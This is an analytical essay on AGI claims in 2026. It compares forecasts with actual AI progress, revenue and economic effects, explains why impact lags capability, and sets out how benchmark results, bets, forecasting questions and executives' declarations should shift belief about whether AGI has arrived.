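No benchmark moved even twice as far as these forecasters expected. The biggest overshoot was in revenue, which measures change in the world rather than progress in the laboratory. Only public concern, as measured by polls of Americans, changed by about a tenth as much as expected. It hardly moved, though some respondents had expected alarm about jobs and safety to make it jump.

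The scenario *AI 2027* set an even more demanding baseline. AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified fell well short, with the best model reaching 74.5% by the middle of 2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The estimated speed-up of AI research from using AI was also behind, but mainly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

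By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right about the acceleration there and about AI's share of it, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison covers only one part of the scenario and depends on METR's estimate, which has wide uncertainty. It still changed the forecasters' views substantially, and all of them now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

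People with more ordinary expectations forecast much less accurately. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and, more optimistic than most of its members, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so progress he had expected to take four or five years took 13 months.

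AI's results in mathematics over the past few months are the best case for "ten times". In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the order of a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. An AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey instead of the predicted 29, or about 17 times as fast. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

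| Whose expectation | What they forecast | Speed of progress compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Many things, by Todd's rule of thumb | A third as fast to equally fast |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | A mixture of measures | 0.65 to 0.9 times |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath | 4 to 5 times |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | A famous mathematical problem | About 17 times |

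These rows measure different things, so they don't form a single scale. Mathematics is also overrepresented, since people remember the forecasts that failed most spectacularly. Still, most people outside the AI companies and a small group of enthusiasts clearly expected too little.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, even in a tournament with prize money, and language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, as Planned Obsolescence recounts. Todd thinks many of his own forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and, unsure whether this would last, he predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued.

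### Revenue grew faster than people expected

Forecasts of AI companies' annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, have mostly been too low. If AI had changed the world only a tenth as much as people expected, sales would probably have been disappointing.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
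| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | Frontier companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Unknown, but may be lower |

Ajeya Cotra's forecasting errors for 2025 were nearly the reverse of what the claim describes. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and had been "much too bearish" about revenue. She noted that this contradicts the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate usefulness.

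Part of her error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure for 2024. The three companies were probably already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, so tripling that would have given about $19 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so her estimate would still have been too low, but not embarrassingly low.

A year later she forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a gain a third larger than she expected. She also forecast $110 billion in revenue by December, and OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached that by July, even without xAI. Progress and revenue both look likely to beat her forecasts for 2026.

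Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did forecast more revenue than arrived, sketching about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged the industry to be well behind this. But the two largest companies together reached the figure by summer, though this would still fall short if a single company was expected to do it.

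Revenue can overstate change, because some customers are only experimenting and others are start-ups spending investors' money. It can also understate change, because prices fall so fast. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been dropping about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a company can get the same help a year later while the seller earns a fortieth of the revenue from it.

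### Growth, productivity and jobs

The American economy is growing quickly, but this could reflect heavy spending on AI rather than much work done by AI. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) reported that consumer spending and investment in AI had pushed up the government's latest estimate. Building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody ever does anything useful with it.

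Productivity is a better place to look for the work AI does. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, while AI improved faster than ever.

Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. This change also exceeded expectations, as most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI cuts the time these tasks take by a third, and they are of average length, we should expect it to save 1.9% of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year. That would matter a good deal over a decade, but an ordinary change in the business cycle could easily hide it. So the productivity figures are compatible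 with AI being quite useful where people use it, and also with it being nearly useless.

Even programmers find it hard to tell how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later estimated four times. A METR study published in February 2026 found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. In an earlier randomised trial, experienced developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Since estimates for programmers range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, national statistics are unlikely to settle how much AI helps everyone else.

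AI has had no large visible effect on employment either, and Todd notes that most forecasters had expected none by now. The claim that the world has changed a tenth as much as expected is therefore true only for people who, like Altman, expected AI to remove many jobs quickly.

Call centres are one of the first places where job losses from AI should appear. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), found global employment in call centres 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline ended more than a decade of growth and coincided with the rise of chatbots. But the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) in The Straits Times. A 5.3% fall over nearly three years is a real change for the people who lost their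 jobs, but the occupation is still very far from disappearing.

The share of income that goes to workers has also fallen. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), from International Business Times, puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. If that holds, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We would expect this if companies were replacing people with software, but also if profits were high for some other reason.

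That share comes to over $15 trillion a year. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning worldwide in July is less than 1% of it. Because AI revenue started from almost nothing, it can beat nearly every forecast while most people notice little difference.

### Delay

The simplest explanation for a gap between ability and impact is that impact comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to last decades, but with growth this fast a short one is enough. Suppose that capability grows tenfold a year, and that the impact of each advance arrives two years after it:

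impact now = capability two years ago = capability now / 10² = capability now / 100

Impact is then a hundredth of what current capability would imply. The gap is the same in the original claim, since ten times the progress with a tenth of the change makes the ratio of progress to change a hundred times what people expected. A two-year delay could produce this gap with no other obstacle. With a one-year delay, impact would be a tenth of what capability would imply.

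In this example, impact also grows tenfold a year, so it would not feel small for long. Even if capability stopped growing today, impact would rise a hundredfold over the next two years. That doesn't seem to fit the "smoother and slower" transition that Altman is grateful for.

The example is flawed because it treats capability and impact as if they had the same units, and nobody knows how much impact a tenfold longer time horizon should have. With a delay of 20 years, today's impact would be a hundred-billion-billionth of what it should be, which is meaningless. The example still shows that fast progress makes even quick adoption look slow.

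Altman gives two reasons for the delay, and they imply different futures. The first is inertia, which suggests gradual change as people drop old habits and contracts expire. The second is that AI hasn't had its "iPhone moment", which he called "mostly a product failure". The Palm Treo he owned in about 2003 already had most of the technology an iPhone would need, but not the right design. If AI is in the same position, change could stay slow for years and then speed up suddenly when somebody finds the right design.

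His own habits also suggest that some of the missing change may never arrive, however good the models become. He still reads his own email, although he says he has a better way to do it. He tried letting AI answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI", but gave up almost at once. TechRadar reports that the quality of the replies had little to do with this, and that he didn't want to hand over his dealings with people. That preference might remain even after inertia wears off.

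OpenAI alone has more than a billion weekly users, but people have been slow to move from asking AI questions to giving it whole pieces of work. OpenAI called the difference between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense".

### Bottlenecks

A job can resist AI even when everyone is keen to use it. Suppose that AI makes half of a job ten times as fast and does nothing for the other half. A task that took ten hours now takes five hours for the part AI can't help with and half an hour for the rest, or 5.5 hours altogether. The job as a whole is only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

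overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI ten times better at what it already does barely helps in the top row, but extending it to more of the work helps a great deal. So a long period in which better models seem to change little could end quite suddenly once AI can do nearly all of a job.

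Lifland and colleagues use a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks such an AI would make coding 20 times as fast. A simple extrapolation starts with coding twice as fast in August 2026 and doubles the gain beyond normal speed every five months. It reaches 20 times normal speed in May 2028. But if coding is half of a researcher's job and nothing else gets faster, the researcher will then be 1.9 times as fast as without AI.

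Amdahl's law makes the pessimistic assumption that extra code can't substitute for other work. The formula that METR applied to Anthropic's programmers would give a higher figure for the original example, 3.2 times (the square root of ten), because researchers can change how they work when code is plentiful and easy to produce. They might build ten versions of a tool instead of thinking hard about which one to build. A courier firm that gets its paperwork done ten times as fast has fewer such options, because its vans still have to cross town.

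*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a future in which bottlenecks persist even inside the AI companies. Those companies face few barriers to adopting their own tools, but AI doesn't supply the conceptual breakthroughs they need, so it makes the people looking for them only about twice as productive. The prediction that AI won't supply such breakthroughs has held up poorly in mathematics, but it remains plausible for research where checking an idea takes months of experiments.

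The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. One argument made in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Ege Erdil was that extra horsepower was only one of many changes behind the Industrial Revolution, and that very smart AI will likewise be one part of a larger transition. On this view, we shouldn't expect the models alone to bring great change, any more than we would expect it from a steam engine delivered to a medieval village.

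### Unreliable models and misleading tests

Unreliability could also explain the gap. Suppose a piece of office work has 20 steps and any mistake spoils it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98%. The improvement from 95% to 99% looks like a small gain on a nearly saturated benchmark of single steps, but it could make the AI reliable enough for an employer to use for real work.

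Different kinds of work tolerate different error rates, so this explanation predicts that AI will transform occupations one at a time. Programming would change early, because tests catch many mistakes before they do harm, while work in which mistakes are serious and hard to notice would change late.

Tests may also overstate what AI can do even when it makes few mistakes. Naam argues this from the short time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. If he is right, AI has changed the world little because, for most purposes, it isn't yet as capable as its scores imply. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes some unusual tests of this, including a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the difference between clean tests and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved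 questions in forecasting AGI.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see over the next few years |
|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Impact keeps rising for years, even if models stop improving |
| No good product yet | Little change, then a very fast rise |
| Bottlenecks | Big gains on particular tasks and small ones for whole jobs, until AI can do nearly all of a job |
| Unreliability | Sudden adoption in one occupation after another as error rates fall |
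| Effects missing from statistics | Clear gains in individual companies before any in national figures |
| Tests that overstate ability | New records on tests, but little benefit even for companies that adopt AI eagerly |

AI companies are the most useful place to compare these explanations, because their staff are eager to use AI and get the best models first. They would already be seeing enormous gains if inertia were the whole explanation, and hardly any if the tests were badly misleading. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which falls between the two. This suggests that inertia explains a good part of the gap in the wider economy, but that bottlenecks or unreliability would remain without it. However, the estimate covers only one company and a kind of work that suits AI unusually well.

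Events over the next year should distinguish between the more extreme positions. In the debate that Patel published in November, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, who puts more weight on bottlenecks, expected AI that could beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that could fold laundry at about human speed. Even Erdil's more cautious forecast would be a large advance, though laundry-folding robots wouldn't transform the economy by themselves.

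### What the gap says about AGI

If AGI is defined by ability, a small effect on the economy is not a direct objection to the claim that it has been reached, since a system that met the definition might still be too expensive or too new to have had much effect. The significance of the small effect depends on its cause. If people haven't got round to using the models, or the statistics miss the benefits, the small effect isn't evidence about what the models can do, but if the models make too many mistakes for anyone to rely on them, it counts against their being AGI.

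Whether a bottleneck counts against an AI depends on its cause. If a drug takes years to reach patients because trials take years, the delay doesn't count against the AI that designed the drug. But if a research team is waiting for a person to decide which experiment is worth running, the bottleneck is a mental task that the AI is failing to do.

The gap between claimed progress and observed change matters more when AGI is defined in economic terms. OpenAI's Charter defines it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Companies would have a strong motive to use a system that could do this cheaply, so if the economy stayed the same for long enough, we could conclude that no such system existed.

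We can't conclude this yet about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, so the third-quarter figures cover less than four weeks of its use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Astra meets the Charter's definition. They think the chance that national statistics would show almost no change after three months is 90% if it does and 98% if it doesn't. Seeing almost no change should then lower their estimate only to 48%. If the chances of seeing so little change after five years were 10% and 95%, seeing it would lower their estimate from 50% to about 10%.

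Some people use a stronger economic definition, under which AGI arrives only when AI has taken over most paid work. By that standard AGI is not here, because people still do most of that work, and no benchmark result could show otherwise. It may not be far off, though. At 47% growth a quarter, the slower pace that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, July's $100 billion would grow to equal half of all American pay in a little under three years. Revenue almost certainly won't grow that fast for that long, since each doubling needs far more chips and customers than the last. Still, the quiet economy of 2026 doesn't prove that AI will stay unimportant, because that conclusion relies on the current level of revenue, which has been growing about fivefold every year.

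## What evidence would settle whether AGI has been reached

Evidence is decisive only when it is much more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Many impressive results and embarrassing mistakes don't meet that standard. Three months with little change in national statistics are hardly evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because we would expect that either way.

### How much a result should change our minds

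Suppose someone has settled on a definition of AGI and thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model meets it. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The model then saturates a well-known benchmark. An AGI would do that 95% of the time, but a model that fell short of AGI would also do it 60% of the time, because developers are good at training models for benchmarks. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be AGI, and 190 of those would saturate the benchmark. So would 480 of the 800 that aren't AGI:

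chance of AGI = 190 / (190 + 480) ≈ 28%

Now suppose that the model instead works unaided for months in many ordinary jobs, as well as the people who usually do them. An AGI would manage this 90% of the time and a lesser model only 2% of the time:

chance of AGI = 180 / (180 + 16) ≈ 92%

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. This ratio is about 1.6 for the benchmark (95/60) and 45 for the months of work (90/2). The odds of AGI after the result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

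The same reasoning applies to failures. An AGI would fail to saturate the benchmark only 5% of the time, compared with 40% for a lesser model, so a failure lowers the estimated probability of AGI from 20% to 3%. This benchmark is therefore much better for ruling out AGI than for confirming it, while the months of work are good for both.

| Belief beforehand | Benchmark saturated | Benchmark not saturated | Months of work succeed | Months of work fail |
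|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 0.3% | 48% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 28% | 3% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% | 98% | 9% |

A sceptic who starts at 2% is still undecided after a successful work trial, but a second, independent success would take them to 98%.

The 60% is a guess, but experience suggests it should be high. Models that hardly anyone calls AGI have saturated one benchmark after another. GPT-4.5 did better than real people in a Turing test in 2025, and few people now think it was AGI.

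Companies usually announce a model with a long table of benchmark scores, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores aren't independent. Training that helps a model on one benchmark tends to help on similar ones, so the tenth result adds much less than the first. Ten independent results like the one above would raise the estimate from 20% to 96%, but ten related ones would raise it less.

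A failure that keeps coming up in ordinary work is much stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than one people find by searching for failures. Toby Walsh was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. But people search very hard for such failures and would probably find some in an AGI too, just as psychologists have found optical illusions that fool nearly everyone. If they would find one in 99% of lesser models and 70% of AGIs, finding one lowers the estimated probability that a model is an AGI only from 20% to 15%.

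A result also changes few minds if people already expected it. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that a counterexample found by AI in the summer of 2026 did not cause him to "update my priors about what AI can and can't do", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He may already have known that AI could do such things, so his remark doesn't mean he was unimpressed by it.

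Nobody has run a trial that would justify a ratio of 45. A lesser model's chance of success would be as low as 2% only if outsiders chose the jobs after the developer had finished the model, nobody could quietly correct its work, and the testers published every result, including abandoned jobs. The Remote Labor Index comes closest, but each of its projects ends when the agent delivers the product. In an ongoing job, the worker would then have to handle complaints and changes of plan, and remember things from last month.

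### A bet on ten tasks

A test for AGI is much harder to change after people have agreed on it in public. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, expected rapid progress, unlike Marcus.

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. As an ordinary bet, this would make sense for Brundage only if he were at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

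Ordinary adults are supposed to be able to do the first four tasks, the next two require an expert, and the last four would be difficult even for the most able people alive.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including the plot twists and when to laugh | Unproven; models still misread pictures that people find easy |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Unproven |
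| 3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing facts | Unproven |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Unproven; Astra did very well on small puzzle games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unproven |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unproven; agents often finish a day's programming, but "bug-free" is a stricter standard |
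| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Unproven |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Unproven |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Arguable, if mathematics counts as science |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Close; Astra has formalised a major proof |

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion). That is harder to defend after the autumn's mathematics results. AI has its best claim to success on two of the four tasks that were supposed to be hardest, as we would expect if its abilities are uneven.

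Even task 10 isn't certain. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that build on mathematics already available in computer-checkable form, and suggested testing the AI on 20 papers from different areas. The AI has to get all 20 right, and one with a 97% chance on each paper would do that only 54% of the time.

Brundage needs eight, so he can't win without at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. A reader objected under the original post that very few people could do any of these three, so the tasks go beyond AGI and are close to superintelligence. Forrester made the same complaint in September and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but he answered Jensen Huang's announcement by pointing to the bet instead.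 But the bet predates that definition by about ten months, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra.

Forrester is right that the bet sets a very high standard, so only a pass would be strong evidence. Suppose that an AGI at the level of a well-educated adult had a 10% chance of passing, and a lesser model had a 0.1% chance. A pass would then raise the estimated probability that the model is an AGI from 20% to 96%, but a failure would lower it only to 18%. If Marcus wins, the result will therefore be very weak evidence about whether AGI exists by the more modest definitions.

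The wording also leaves the judges a lot to decide. "Pulitzer-caliber" is partly a matter of taste. The rules don't allow ten completely separate systems, but they do allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work on each task. A developer could therefore train a model for the ten tasks, which have been public for two years. The judges can even count a task as feasible if no AI has attempted it. That is fair to Brundage, since a company may see no profit in writing obituaries, but it means the judges would be relying on expert opinion instead of a test.

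Some predictions are precise enough to leave much less room for argument. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 met that standard in February 2026, with a METR estimate of 12 hours. Another of Khoja's predictions is about an AI that catches chess players who touch a piece without moving it, which is against the rules, and misses fewer than 1% of blatant violations. But each prediction covers only a small part of what people mean by AGI.

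### What the forecasting questions ask

The dates for AGI that journalists quote often come from two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The stricter one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), requires a single system to meet four criteria. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and ask difficult questions to expose the machine, according to the copy of the criteria on the prediction market Manifold. The others are a robotics task that involves assembling a model, a broad academic exam called MMLU, and programming problems called APPS.

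The easier question is about "weakly general" AI, which has to do things that a typical college-educated person finds easy, such as SAT problems. Both questions require the system to be "unified". The rule, which Matuschak quotes, excludes a collection of specialised programs combined just for the purpose.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
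| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | | April 2030 |

The Metaculus estimate for general AI is now 15 April 2030, after moving three and a half years closer in a little over a year. The forecasts are still very uncertain. When the estimate was November 2030, the range was March 2028 to October 2036.

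The forecasting record on weakly general AI is less impressive. In 2023, The Decoder reported an estimate that it would arrive in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in 2020. January 2026 has passed, and forecasters now expect it in September 2027.

Both questions ask when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the system, so the estimate is partly a forecast of when somebody will run the tests, as well as when a system could pass them. A company whose system could pass might never bother with a two-hour Turing test or a model kit, since neither brings in customers.

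The stricter question can also be resolved without running the tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised* accepts either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria, with a committee vote if people disagree. Brockman's "I think we're there" wouldn't qualify, because he didn't mention the criteria. If an executive claimed that a system met each criterion, forecasters would have to debate what counts as "credible".

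People disagree about whether the stricter question is too easy or too hard. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. Its creator worried that a rigid model which couldn't develop new abilities might still pass. A post summarised by Longterm Wiki warns that a system could meet the criteria without being able to act independently enough to replace workers. Matuschak, however, thought the criteria sounded more like weak superintelligence than AGI.

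Both complaints can be right. An AI could pass all four parts of the Metaculus test and still be unable to learn a bookkeeper's job, or it could do every desk job and fail the test because it can't assemble a scale model. Anyone who thinks AGI doesn't need a body should expect it before the date Metaculus forecasts.

### Signs of a fast timeline

The software developer Steve Newman asked what we should see beforehand if AGI is near. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from January 2025, he argued that the most important sign would be AI speeding up AI research, but worried that people outside the companies wouldn't be able to see it. He therefore suggested several signs that the public could watch for:

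- Reasoning models improve at real work that has no clear right answer.
- AI handles long jobs that depend on a lot of background, instead of short exchanges in a chat window.
- AI invents fewer facts and becomes harder to trick.
- People adopt it widely in everyday life and at work.
- Larger models still bring big improvements, and spending on data centres keeps rising fast.
- Researchers make about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including one that lets AI keep learning.

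Nearly two years later, spending and adoption have followed the fast path, and agents now work on much longer jobs. AI has improved less at work that requires judgement, as METR and Epoch AI both found, and it still doesn't learn continually from experience as people do. Newman was also right to worry about secrecy, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

Some of these signs are far better evidence than others. Spending on data centres would rise if AGI were near, but also if investors wrongly believed it was, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. Companies can raise their user numbers by giving the product away, and can call any new method a breakthrough. Continual learning would be much stronger evidence, because people have been looking for it for years and ordinary use would soon expose a model that only seemed to have it.

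Faster research would be ambiguous evidence too. If AI sped up only the coding while people still came up with all the important ideas, some would conclude that AGI was a year or two away, and others would expect progress to stall.

### The panel that was going to decide

For six months, OpenAI had a contract under which independent experts would check any declaration of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and was expected to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI.

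The reported threshold of $100 billion in profits was easier to check than the Charter's definition, but profits are a poor measure of whether a system is AGI. A company could earn that much from a narrow product, and an AGI that was too expensive to run might never earn it.

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that OpenAI also had a reason to declare AGI early, to regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had a reason to make this difficult. In October 2025, they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

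In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the panel.

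Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and he is almost certainly right, since Brockman has said the same. The only open question is the research rights, which the April announcement doesn't discuss. In any case, it seems that OpenAI no longer had to convince a panel by the time Brockman and Huang made their claims.

The panel might not have settled much anyway. None of the announcements Willison quotes explains how the experts would be chosen or what definition of AGI they would apply. If it was still the profit threshold, applying it would have required accounting expertise more than AI expertise. But the idea was good, because people outside the company making the claim would have made the decision.

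### How to judge a new claim

Someone who hears that AGI has arrived can work through six questions.

1. Which definition does the claim use? It should be one that somebody published before the results came in. Otherwise people can choose a definition to fit the model.
2. Which system is it about? The answer should name one model and its harness, not a company's best results from several models.
3. Which people is the system compared with? An average adult, a typical professional and the best expert in the world are very different standards.
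4. What were the conditions? The important ones are the time and money available, the number of attempts, the tools, and any human help.
5. Who ran the test? It matters who chose the tasks and graded the answers, and whether they gain from the result.
6. Which failures did the testers disclose? Ten successes mean one thing out of ten attempts and another out of a thousand.

The last step is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

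Jensen Huang's post of 6 September 2026, for example, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra but didn't define AGI. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had suggested to him that AGI could mean an AI able to start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and then pointed out that the company didn't have to stay that valuable: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." The September post doesn't indicate whether he was still using that definition.

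He named the system, Astra, which some people who claim AGI don't do. But he described it by the number of Nvidia chips used to train it, which he first gave as 300,000 and then corrected to 100,000, according to Fortune (2026). The number of chips doesn't measure what Astra can do. He also didn't specify a group of people to compare it with or the conditions of any test.

For those, readers have to turn to results that others published. ARC Prize's tests were independent and had a human baseline, but most of the other scores came from OpenAI, which sells the model. AGI Society lists 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and, even with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The model clearly failed often on both, but without a human score for comparison it is hard to know how bad those failures are.

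One crypto executive called Huang the "most credible referee", but Huang also sells the chips and had already declared AGI once that year, so he might well have declared it again whether or not Astra was AGI. If he had a 60% chance of posting if Astra was AGI and a 50% chance if it wasn't (again, invented numbers), his post should raise a 20% estimate that Astra was AGI to 23%. The independent test results deserve more weight than the post, but they cover much less than the range of abilities AGI would require.

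So Huang's claim is unproven, though it may still be true. Someone could make it testable by claiming, for example, that Astra, with a particular harness and no human help, can do 50 named office jobs for six months at least as well as the median person who holds them.

### Where evidence runs out

Suppose outsiders ran that trial and Astra succeeded in 45 of the 50 jobs, but it learned only by keeping notes and couldn't handle physical objects. Everyone might accept these results and still disagree about whether Astra was AGI. It would have a good case under OpenAI's Charter if the 50 jobs were typical of most economically valuable work. It would fail the strict Metaculus question because it couldn't assemble the model kit. Hendrycks and colleagues might give it little credit for long-term memory because they consider notes a workaround.

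No further experiment on Astra would settle that disagreement, because it is about which definition to use. Asking both people what they expect to happen in a particular trial can show whether an argument is of this kind. If an enthusiast and a sceptic expect Astra to succeed in the same 45 jobs and fail in the same five, they disagree only about what "AGI" means. If one expects 45 successes and the other expects ten, they disagree about what the model can do, and they could bet on it, as Marcus and Brundage did.

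The choice of definition still matters when a law or contract depends on it, as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did. But the best definition depends on its purpose. A government preparing for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI can do and at what cost, so a test of paid work suits it best. Someone worried about AI improving itself without people should watch how well it does AI research, even if the same system can't keep a bakery's accounts.
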